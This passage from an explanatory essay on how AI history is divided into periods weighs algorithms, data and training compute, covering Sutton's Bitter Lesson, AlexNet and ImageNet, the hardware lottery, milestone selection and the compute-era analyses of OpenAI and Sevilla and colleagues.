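In Go, human games were the scarce input, but computing power could replace them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that people have played only about 30 million proper games in the history of Go. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, used none of them and learned instead by playing itself, which they estimate it did on the order of a hundred million times. Zhang and colleagues class AlphaGo as driven by data, while Wu and colleagues put it in the compute phase. It would be hard to call either wrong, because the computers were producing the data.

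Growth rates can also be a misleading guide to which input matters most. Suppose the laptop that trains the digit network from the first section becomes a hundred times faster, while the number of labelled images stays at 1,000. Compute has grown fastest, but it only shortens a training run that already took less than a tenth of a second. More images would probably improve the network more.

The label "age of algorithms" fits the first two decades or so, if it means that algorithms were scarce. In the 1950s and 1960s nobody had a practical way to train a network with several layers. The claim is much weaker for the 1980s, because several important methods already existed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the mathematician Cauchy had proposed gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error, in 1847. A Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, described backpropagation, an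 efficient way to calculate the adjustments for every layer, in a 1970 master's thesis. Kunihiko Fukushima designed a convolutional network, the type that later won the ImageNet contest, in 1980. In DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, dated the theory behind statistical learning to the 1970s.

Wu and colleagues give evidence against their own label, the "age of algorithms". They write that the neural networks of the 1980s often stalled because large datasets were not widely available and specialised hardware didn't exist. If so, AI was short of data and computing power for about the last 25 years of that age. Researchers did still lack some important ideas. Long short-term memory, a design from the 1990s, made it much easier for networks to learn from long sequences. Researchers also lacked the transformer, but it arrived in 2017, during the compute phase.

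Whether algorithms improved fastest depends on the task. Computers went from a few thousand operations a second in the mid-1950s to Deep Blue's 11 billion in 1997, a factor of around three million, or a doubling about every two years. These figures measure the speed of the machines available. The compute researchers used for training is recorded separately and has its own proposed eras. Algorithms have no common unit of measurement, but in some cases they improved even faster.

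Deep Blue used alpha-beta pruning, which researchers already had by the early 1960s. With ten options at every move, looking ten moves ahead by brute force means checking ten billion sequences. Pruning abandons a line of play as soon as one strong reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already found. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it needs to check only about 200,000 sequences, a 50,000-fold saving. At twenty moves ahead, the saving is five-billion-fold. Pruning could therefore reduce computing time more than forty years of faster machines, but only if the search was deep enough and the program happened to try good moves early. This gain came only once, while hardware speed kept doubling.

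The last test is whether better algorithms would have helped most. For symbolic programs they probably would have, since the combinatorial explosion cancelled out most of the benefit of faster machines. Statistical methods stood to gain more from faster machines. IBM's speech recogniser, for example, worked in 1984 but was far too slow. The term "age of algorithms" therefore generalises a problem of symbolic AI to the whole field.

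Even for symbolic AI, Wu's scheme leaves out the work of writing rules, which Highnam (2019) called costly and slow in testimony to the US Senate. In Zhang's scheme, this work would fit under knowledge.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the best-known argument for explaining the whole history in terms of computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that general methods that exploit computation have turned out the most effective, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their current computers were the only ones they would ever have, so they build their own understanding of the problem into their methods. This helps at first, but eventually it stops helping, and a method with less human knowledge and far more calculation overtakes theirs.

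A made-up example shows why sensible people keep making this mistake. Suppose a program built on expert knowledge scores 70 on a test and gains one point each time computing power doubles, while a general method scores 50 but gains five points per doubling. The general method catches up after five doublings, or ten years if computing power doubles every two years. A researcher with a three-year grant is right to choose the expert knowledge, because that program will still be ahead when the grant ends.

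Sutton gave four cases. In chess, massive search on special hardware beat methods based on how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the addition of learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn what to look for replaced methods that searched for edges or simple three-dimensional shapes.

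Algorithms still matter in Sutton's argument. The winner in every case was an algorithm, and a faster computer would have done little for the methods that lost. Sutton claims that extra compute helps most in the long run, provided that somebody has found a method that can use it. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could use it without limit.

The lesson is also hard to reconcile with a single age of compute, because the change reached different fields at different times. It came to speech recognition gradually over decades, to chess by 1997 and to Go about twenty years later. A boundary in 2012 reflects the date for image recognition. People also disagree about what individual cases show. Sutton's chess example is Deep Blue, which Zhang uses to illustrate AI built on knowledge. Both descriptions are accurate, since Deep Blue used masters' games and searched 200 million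 positions a second.

Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the successful systems had moved human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. People designed that feature, and without it training would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the layout of each network and add knowledge to the training data by labelling it. Sutton had already partly conceded the point by acknowledging that modern vision systems still build in convolution and a few similar assumptions.

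Brooks also objected to the cost, and thought comparisons of methods should count the total, including electricity and human work. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Chips were also improving more slowly, and some computer architects reported that the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty.

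The worry about slower chips has turned out to be the weakest of these, because companies bought far more chips and the largest training runs kept growing. He was right about who could pay for those runs. His main argument, that human effort moves elsewhere, has also held up fairly well. For example, OpenAI used people's judgements of a language model's answers to adjust the model, which it called InstructGPT. Baciak and colleagues point out that, for following instructions, evaluators preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so human feedback had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

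Still, large language models have mostly strengthened Sutton's case. One general design, trained on enormous amounts of text, now does work that researchers once split among separate hand-built systems for grammar, translation and question answering. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agreed that compute combined with general methods "keeps winning", but asked what limits there are to the problems it can solve.

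Two later tests give Sutton's argument only limited support. Wikipedia's entry *Bitter lesson* cites a review of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. This shows what researchers came to believe, but they could have been following a fashion. The entry also cites reinforcement learning experiments in which general techniques for stabilising training beat techniques designed specifically for reinforcement learning. These results support Sutton's preference for general methods, but not necessarily the importance of compute.

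A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a compromise in which developers build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and the system learns the rest from examples. Convolution is a good example of such knowledge. I think most of the practical disagreement is about how much more of it there is to find.

### A network of research threads

Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp object to presenting AI's history as a sequence. Their book, *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), treats AI as a web of research threads that emerge, recombine and sometimes fade. According to VUB (2026), the Brussels university where Steels and Dooms are professors, they stress that an abandoned idea can become relevant again decades later. Backpropagation is an obvious example. It appeared in 1970, became well known in 1986 and succeeded on a large scale in 2012, so every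 scheme in the table has to split its history between periods.

The book's main tool is the phylo-epistemic network, a kind of family tree for ideas in which branches can also join. In *Phylo-Epistemic Networks for Understanding the Science of Artificial Intelligence*, van Trijp describes it as a graph of the interactions between research communities, concepts and technical innovations. His case study follows work at Sony's Paris laboratory, founded in 1996, on how a population of language users could develop a language from scratch, a question that led the researchers far from the mainstream. He argues that such graphs can identify lines of research that died out, often from lack of resources rather than failure.

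That last claim is hard to check, because a line of research that lost its funding early leaves few results to judge it by. The case study also isn't an independent test, because Steels launched the programme it describes and van Trijp has worked on that programme for over twenty years. But the basic point about threads doesn't depend on the case study.

The network shows where the ideas came from, but computing power still helps to explain when they became useful. Asked why large companies now dominate AI, Steels said in VUB's *Should universities gain greater control over AI research* that the techniques had often existed for decades, but that there was only now enough data and computing power to scale them up. This is close to Sutton's argument.

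Steels and his co-authors worry that today's dominant methods are crowding out the alternatives. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) discusses one way this could happen, the "hardware lottery", in which a method wins because it suits the chips that happen to be available. Koch and Peterson (2024) look beyond algorithms, compute and data. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, they use interviews and computational analyses to argue that benchmarking, the practice of ranking methods by their scores on shared tests, created the conditions for deep learning.

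The NOMIS Foundation's *Mapping the Evolution of AI* describes a current project, which includes Steels, to measure whether AI research really is narrowing. If it is, a label based on the dominant method will describe the research of the 2020s better than it described that of the 1980s, when the work that later mattered most was done outside the mainstream.

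## Which events are used as boundaries, and what do they mark?

People who disagree about what drove each period of AI still tend to use the same few events as boundaries. Eight come up often: the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the 1986 work on backpropagation, Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, AlexNet in 2012, AlphaGo in 2016, the transformer in 2017, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Depending on the event, the boundary can mark the first statement of an idea, a demonstration that the idea works, its wide adoption by researchers, or a surge of public attention.

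The events used as boundaries can be decades apart for a single idea. Fukushima's convolutional network, for example, dates from 1980. Yann LeCun trained a convolutional network with backpropagation in 1989, and banks later used such networks to read cheques, but most computer vision researchers took no interest in them until 2012.

| Event | What it mainly marks | First statement of the main idea |
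|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | Statement of an aim | 1950, Turing's paper on machine thinking |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | Adoption by neural-network researchers | 1970 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Demonstration and public attention | By the early 1960s (alpha-beta pruning) |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Demonstration and adoption | 1980 (convolutional networks) |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Demonstration and public attention | 1950s (learning by self-play, in draughts) |
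| Transformer, 2017 | Statement of a design | 2017 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Demonstration | 2017 (transformer) |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Public attention | 2017 (transformer) |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The 1986 work was also a demonstration, because it showed networks learning several layers of features for language and vision tasks, as the historian Hansen Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. But the basic method was sixteen years old by then, and the main change was that more people knew about it. The transformer paper described a design and also reported translation results. Researchers adopted the design over the next few years, partly because it made better use of training compute, and most of the public first encountered it in 2022 through ChatGPT. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that people at his university who mention artificial intelligence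 now almost certainly mean generative AI.

The starting point is also disputed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher in Switzerland, dated the field to Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of proof and computation rather than to Dartmouth in 1956, where it got its name. He argued in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2006) that "it is the thing that counts, not its name".

The kind of event chosen also affects whether a history seems driven by algorithms or by infrastructure. When a boundary marks the demonstration of an old idea, something other than the idea must have changed, and often it was the computers, as with Deep Blue. A history with boundaries at the early 1960s, 1970 and 1980 would give ideas much more of the credit for the same seventy years of research. Only two of the eight events mark a first statement, and Dartmouth stated an aim rather than a method, so the usual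 list favours infrastructure before anyone has measured its contribution.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

Several schemes place a boundary at 2012 because of AlexNet, a convolutional network. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network. AlexNet took a colour photograph and gave a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as leopard or container ship. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, compared with 2,368 weights in the example network from the first section.

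ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began it in 2007, and it grew to more than 14 million pictures in about 22,000 categories. From 2010, entrants in an annual contest trained their programs on about 1.2 million of these pictures. A program could offer five labels for each test picture, and its answer counted as an error only if the right label was not among them.

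Histories usually quote AlexNet's error as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra pictures from the full ImageNet collection. Five networks without them reached 16.4%, and a single network reached 18.2%. Even the single network beat the runner-up, an average of several classifiers from the University of Tokyo, by eight points.

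The Tokyo program worked like most computer vision programs at the time. Researchers chose what to measure in a picture, such as the directions of edges in each small patch, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on the measurements. AlexNet instead learned what to look for from the pixels. The older approach seemed to have stalled, since the 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

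The table combines the organisers' record, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), with later results from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The last column gives the fall in error as a share of the previous winner's error.

| Year | Winner | Error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
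| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% (over two years) |

The error rate fell most in 2012 when measured in percentage points, but the drops in 2014 and 2015 were larger as a share of the remaining error. AlexNet was therefore the first of several big improvements, which makes it roughly suitable as a boundary, although the two contests before 2012 are a small baseline.

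Adoption was fast. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students had formed. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

### What was new

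AlexNet's training method and basic design were old. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who had been sceptical of neural networks, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that the main design features were the same as in the 1980s. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers, one fewer than AlexNet, but only 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet.

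It did use some newer ideas. Each unit replaced negative sums with zero, whereas older networks passed every sum through a smooth S-shaped curve. On a smaller test network, this made learning about six times faster. Dropout randomly switched off half the units in two of the layers for each training picture. This stopped units from relying too heavily on one another and made the network less likely to memorise the pictures. The team also trained on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the number of pictures by 2,048, though the copies were very similar.

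Krizhevsky and colleagues measured what some of the smaller changes contributed. Spreading a bigger network over two graphics cards cut the error by 1.2 percentage points. Damping units whose neighbours were very active cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring units cut it by 0.3. These add up to 2.7 points, about a third of a single network's lead over the runner-up, although adding them is crude. The researchers gave no comparable figure for dropout, which they considered essential for a network of that size.

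The hardware was newer than most of the ideas. Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, sold for video games, in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. One training run took five or six days and went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. Until 2007, anyone using a graphics card for other work had to express the calculation as drawing operations. Nvidia's CUDA software removed that obstacle. Demand for it was weak, and according to Understanding AI, downloads fell for three years after 2009.

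ImageNet was also new. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, cut that to about two years. The dataset attracted little interest at first, and the conference that accepted Li's paper in 2009 put it in a poster session.

### What would have happened without each ingredient

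An earlier paper, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), reported that a graphics card trained networks about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. If each of Krizhevsky's two graphics cards had the same speedup, a training run would have taken more than a year on a single ordinary processor. Understanding AI puts the speedup in the hundreds, which would make it several years. Krizhevsky also spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, so he needed more than one run.

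Without graphics cards, deep learning would probably have come later, and from a company with a data centre rather than from two graduate students. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

Four image-recognition contests in 2011 and 2012 suggest what would have happened without ImageNet. Schmidhuber's laboratory won them with a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others had built to run on graphics cards, but the contests used much smaller datasets than ImageNet and did not change the field. A network as big as AlexNet would also have done badly on such small datasets, because it tended to memorise its training data even with ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. PASCAL VOC, the best-known earlier contest, had fewer than 20,000.

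The newer algorithmic ideas look easier to do without. If the six-fold slowdown held for the full network, training with the old S-shaped curve would have taken about five weeks instead of six days. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought they could not have experimented with such large networks that way, but one long run would have been possible. In 2017 Malik wrote that dropout was "not so crucial any more", because researchers had found other methods. A team without these ideas might have trained a smaller network and won by a smaller margin.

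AlexNet's competitors had the same images, and at least one group, at the University of Amsterdam, had used a graphics card for its 2011 entry. Without a convolutional network, the competitors' errors stayed around 26% or higher.

Whether 2012 was an algorithmic or an infrastructural boundary depends on what AlexNet is compared with. It had a better algorithm than its rivals of that year, since everyone had the same data and could buy the same graphics cards. But its algorithm was similar to that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s, while its data and compute were vastly greater. The comparison over time is the relevant one for dividing history into periods, so 2012 is better described as a boundary in infrastructure and data. Looking back in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues themselves called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". The dataset also partly depended on infrastructure,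 since its pictures came from the web and a worldwide online workforce labelled them.

AlexNet only partly supports the choice by Wu and colleagues to start their compute phase in 2012. It was trained on two gaming graphics cards. By then, suitable chips were cheap and people could program them. Companies built enormous data centres later, partly because of AlexNet.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a general version of this argument. Sara Hooker, then at Google, introduced the term to describe a method winning because it suits the available chips and software. Her main example is neural networks, which lost out to other methods for decades before they prevailed.

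An ordinary processor is good at long chains of varied instructions, but it fetches data through a narrow channel and works through the instructions more or less in order. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Each multiplication is simple and most don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once has a huge advantage. Games need such chips to draw different parts of the screen at the same time, and Hooker considers it a fluke that they also suited neural networks.

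In the 1980s, Hinton and others were already arguing that neural networks would require massively parallel machines. A few companies did build parallel computers, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but designed them for the logic-based languages of symbolic AI. Chips made specially for neural networks appeared in the 1990s but soon disappeared because too few people wanted them. Designing a new chip takes two or three years and, by the estimate Hooker cites, costs $30 million to $80 million, an expense that gamers' purchases covered for graphics cards.

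Proving that an idea lost the hardware lottery requires showing that it would have succeeded on different hardware, which Hooker concedes is hard. A 2010 experiment by Cireşan and colleagues comes close to showing this. They used a graphics card to train a large but simple network, without convolution, by plain backpropagation. It misread 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits, against 39 and 40 for the best previous methods, which were more complicated. Their largest network took 114 hours to train on the card and would have taken roughly six months on an ordinary processor. They concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

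A margin of four digits is slim, and the network also learned from an unlimited supply of distorted copies of the training images, a technique others had developed by 2003. Still, the experiment shows that an old algorithm could match or beat newer ones once it ran on a suitable chip.

The hardware lottery explains less of the delay in recognising photographs, because a researcher in 1995 with a modern graphics card would still have had no ImageNet to train on. Hooker includes 2011 among the years when deeper networks brought jumps on ImageNet, but nobody entered a deep network in the contest until 2012. Unsuitable chips and a shortage of labelled pictures both held neural networks back, and there is no good way to tell which caused the longer delay.

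Research also influences hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language processing, points out that researchers can direct chip design as well as adapt to existing chips. They had little chance to direct it before 2012, but doing so has since become routine, and a successful method now attracts money for hardware that suits it even better. Google, for example, designed chips for neural networks, and Nvidia advertised one of its cards as the fastest for training them.

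That makes it harder for the next unusual idea to succeed. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which was designed to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about chips tuned for transformers, which could put rivals at a disadvantage. One such rival is text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Since 2012, it has become harder to say whether algorithms or hardware came first, because people have been designing each to fit the other.

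### How hindsight selects milestones

AlexNet marks the boundary even though Schmidhuber's laboratory had already won four contests with similar technology, the last on 20 September 2012, ten days before the ImageNet contest. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, attribute this partly to the size of ImageNet, which led people to hope that whatever worked there would work elsewhere. They also argue that AlexNet's win changed how the field judged success. Researchers came to judge methods by their accuracy with plenty of data and compute, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Other methods often did better with small datasets or on problems of cause and effect, and 2012 would matter less if those had remained the important tests.

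The choice of 2012 was less arbitrary than their argument makes it look, though they are right that no single contest can show one approach to be better in general. At least one sceptic had set the test in advance. Malik recalled telling Hinton that computer vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world datasets they used, not by results on handwritten digits. When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence that October, the audience was impressed but doubted that the result would carry over to other tasks. Several groups went back to check. Within a year or two, a modified AlexNet was among the best systems for locating objects in PASCAL VOC, the older and smaller benchmark.

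Schmidhuber's 2006 history shows what an expert considered important before anyone knew the outcome. He judged that in the 1990s and 2000s better hardware had done more for practical AI than new algorithms. Computers were getting about 1,000 times faster per euro each decade, and he saw few if any fundamental breakthroughs in algorithms. He described Deep Blue as a fast computer "running a fairly standard algorithm". He also credited the web with making data far easier to obtain.

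That analysis has held up well, since neural networks did turn out to need better hardware and web data, but his choice of milestone has not. Schmidhuber admitted that recent events are hard to judge, but thought the most important recent development was that AI was becoming a formal science, with mathematical proofs that certain idealised problem-solvers were optimal. He wondered whether people would later see this theory as a milestone, but none of the schemes in the previous section uses it as a boundary. He also had a stake in the theory, having invented one of those problem-solvers. His later *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) opens with the remark that some events become more important over time "in the eyes of certain beholders".

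Schmidhuber's 2006 history also lists major turning points over the past 40,000 years, from the spread of modern humans to the web. The gaps between them halved each time and seemed to converge on about 2040. He advised readers to treat the list with caution, suggesting that individuals and societies may give the same space in memory to longer periods the further back they look, so that important events always seem to be speeding up towards the present.

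The eight milestones of AI fit that rule. One falls within the five years before 2026, two fall five to ten years before, two ten to twenty, one twenty to forty, and two forty to eighty. The intervals lengthen from five years to forty, yet each contains one or two events. A real acceleration would produce the same pattern, so the count alone can't show whether the acceleration is real.

Older lists are a better test, because if memory is responsible, they should be crowded with events from shortly before they were written. Schmidhuber's list fits this pattern. Its highlights of the 1990s and 2000s include a robot car that drove from Munich to Denmark in 1995, walking humanoid robots, Deep Blue and the new theory of optimal problem-solvers. Of these, only Deep Blue is among the eight. One author's list is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the milestones between 2016 and 2022, and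 perhaps the first reasoning models of 2024, will look less important in twenty years. A paper that few people have read may also come to be counted as a milestone, as Seppo Linnainmaa's thesis on backpropagation was.

### Could AGI be a boundary?

The victories of Deep Blue and AlphaGo are convenient milestones because the rules of chess and Go determine who won. The arrival of AGI would be another obvious boundary between periods, but no comparable rule determines whether a system is generally intelligent. Even the ten-domain test on which GPT-5 scored 57% does not remove the problem, because thresholds of 80% and 95% could put the arrival of AGI in different years.

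Expectations about what requires intelligence also change. Schmidhuber noted that people considered chess an intelligent activity when Konrad Zuse designed a chess program in the 1940s. By the time a computer could beat the world champion, many people no longer thought that chess required general intelligence. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

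Sometimes there are good reasons to move the bar. Haigh gave ChatGPT the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about whether to switch doors on a game show, and it explained the answer correctly. He thought that solving it from an understanding of logic, probability and game shows would have been an epoch-defining achievement. He then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching no longer helped, and ChatGPT recommended switching in all of them. Haigh tested the ChatGPT of the time, but his result shows how a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect.

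The history of ImageNet suggests that historians may not use the moment when machines match humans as a boundary. A trained person mislabels about 5% of the contest's pictures. ResNet achieved a lower error rate in 2015, and the organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. Yet the usual boundary is 2012, when the best program still made more than three times as many errors as a person. Researchers cared more about the change of method that year than about when programs became more accurate than people.

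AGI could serve as a dated milestone if somebody fixed a definition and a test beforehand and historians named the definition they were using. Different definitions would produce different dates, possibly years apart. Without an agreed definition and test, people will probably remember the date of a famous product's launch or a company's announcement, which would make AGI a milestone of public attention, like the release of ChatGPT.

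## What does the record of training compute show about where periods begin?

Researchers can use training compute to look for boundaries between periods without starting from famous events. They can estimate it for systems built decades ago, plot the estimates against time and check when growth sped up or slowed down. If there was an age of compute, it should be visible on the plot.

### Estimating compute after the fact

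Most papers don't state how much compute training a system took, so researchers estimate it in one of two ways. They can count the operations in the network and multiply by the number of training examples and passes. Or they can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time, then reduce the result because chips rarely run at full speed. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", used both methods for AlexNet.

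Running one picture through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiplications, each with an addition. As with the digit network in the first section, the corrections triple the total. Training used 1.2 million pictures and about 90 passes:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The other method starts from the two graphics cards. Each could do 1.58 trillion operations a second at best, the run took about 5.5 days (475,000 seconds), and OpenAI assumed that the cards achieved a third of their top speed:

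2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The two results are closer than readers should expect from such estimates. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones. The shortcut used for the digit network, six FLOP per weight, would give a twelfth of the right answer for AlexNet, because convolution reuses the weights across the image.

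The newest systems are often the hardest to estimate, because companies stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the largest public database of AI models, explains in *Estimation* how it handles this. It sometimes relies on second-hand reports about chips and training time, as it did for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It can also fit a curve relating compute to benchmark scores for models whose compute is known, then use the curve to estimate an undisclosed model's compute from its scores. Estimates made this way already assume a relationship between compute and scores, so they can't serve as evidence that compute improves scores, and Epoch advises leaving them out of studies of that question.

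Epoch rates each estimate as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 30. If compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold error shifts a system along the trend by less than ten months, but a 30-fold error shifts it by about two and a half years. An error that large hardly matters over seventy years, but it could hide a recent change of pace or make one appear where there was none. The figures normally cover only the final training run. The figure for AlexNet, for example, leaves out the computing used during the year Krizhevsky spent adjusting and retraining the network.

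### Three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known division of AI's history by compute. It plots the training compute of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and fits separate lines to different groups of systems.

Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months, in a period that "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" calls the Deep Learning Era. The paper dates a Large-Scale Era from late 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo and a few other systems used far more compute than the rest. Among those systems, compute doubled every 9.9 months.

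A doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year:

- before 2010: 2^(12/21.3) ≈ 1.5
- from 2010: 2^(12/5.7) ≈ 4.3
- very large systems from late 2015: 2^(12/9.9) ≈ 2.3

Over ten years, these rates would multiply compute by about 50, two million and 4,500.

Before 2010, training compute grew at a rate close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers in those decades seem to have used more compute mainly because the same money bought faster machines. After 2010 they must have spent more or run their machines for longer, because training compute grew faster than chips improved.

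The third era did not replace the second, so it is not a period in the usual sense. The compute used to train ordinary systems kept doubling about every six months, while very large systems used more compute and followed a separate trend. The third era is also the least certain of the three. The 95% range for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months before 2010 and 4 to 9 months afterwards, so the acceleration is hard to doubt. The range for the very large systems, 8 to 17 months, overlaps slightly with the range for ordinary ones and is based on only 16 systems.

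### Why OpenAI found faster growth

OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, growing more than elevenfold a year. Its 2018 post described four eras, defined by how many graphics cards researchers could use at once. A 2019 addendum added older systems and reduced the eras to two, divided at 2012. Before then, compute had doubled about every two years.

When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the gap between 3.4 and 5.7 months does not come from different estimates of the same systems. They got 4.5 months for the following four years, but 5.7 months for the two stretches together, which is longer than for either stretch alone.

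The line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, raised by AlphaGo and its successors, and the line for the years after that starts about twenty times lower. A single line through all ten years is flatter because it also has to cover this drop. OpenAI's period ended just after the largest AlphaGo runs, so the line fitted to it was about as steep as it could have been.

Training compute stopped growing at the rate OpenAI had reported almost as soon as OpenAI published its analysis. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run roughly 100 times the size of GPT-3's. By Lyzhov's estimate, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

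Sevilla and colleagues considered whether growth had followed a single trend that slowed after 2017, or whether OpenAI had treated two trends as one, combining ordinary systems with very large ones. They favoured the second explanation, partly because companies had suddenly become willing to pay far more for a few projects. One estimate put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later.

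OpenAI's addendum also reported that AI winters had little visible effect on the compute used to train learning systems. This fits Haigh's doubts about a winter in the 1970s but supports them only weakly. The data of Sevilla and colleagues contain only 19 systems from before 2010, or about one every three years, so a six-year winter would typically include only two.

### How firm are the boundaries?

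There is strong evidence that training compute began growing faster around 2010, but the exact year is uncertain. If the deep learning era starts in 2012 instead of 2010, the doubling time after the boundary changes from 5.6 to 5.7 months, and the doubling time before it changes from 21.3 to 19.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump in compute at either date.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" starts the deep learning era in 2010 for historical reasons. By then researchers were already training large networks on graphics cards, and Cireşan's team had matched or beaten the best methods for reading handwritten digits. Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton had run a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition in 2009, and by 2012 four leading speech laboratories agreed that deep learning would bring major advances. So the compute figures are compatible with a boundary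 at AlexNet in 2012, but they give no reason to prefer it to one in 2010.

The evidence for a separate large-scale era is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the very large systems by eye, then looked for a numerical rule that would select the same ones. Under their rule, a system counts as large if the logarithm of its training compute is more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published around the same time.

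Sevilla and colleagues tried lower thresholds for classing a system as large and found that the growth rates hardly changed. This supports the rates, but it does not establish that there are two kinds of system. With a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average, they classed 20 of 83 systems (24%) as large, close to the 22% expected from a single bell curve. With a threshold of 0.54, they classed 39% as large, compared with an expected 29%. The larger gap at the lower threshold hints at a real cluster of large systems, but 83 systems are too few to be sure.

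Record-setting systems, those that used more compute than any before them, provide a better argument for a boundary in late 2015. Their compute jumped around September 2015 but grew at about the same pace before and after, doubling every 7.2 months before the jump and every 7.5 months after it if the two most extreme cases, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are left out. So AlphaGo may mark a one-off rise in what companies would spend on a single project. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models", and *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, called the three eras one of the paper's more speculative contributions.

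### What became of the third era

Epoch AI took over the database and revisited the question in 2024, with three times as many estimates. It dropped the old definition of very large systems and tracked frontier models, those whose training runs were among the ten largest when they were released. This rule doesn't require judging which systems look unusual, and it is less sensitive to a few extreme ones.

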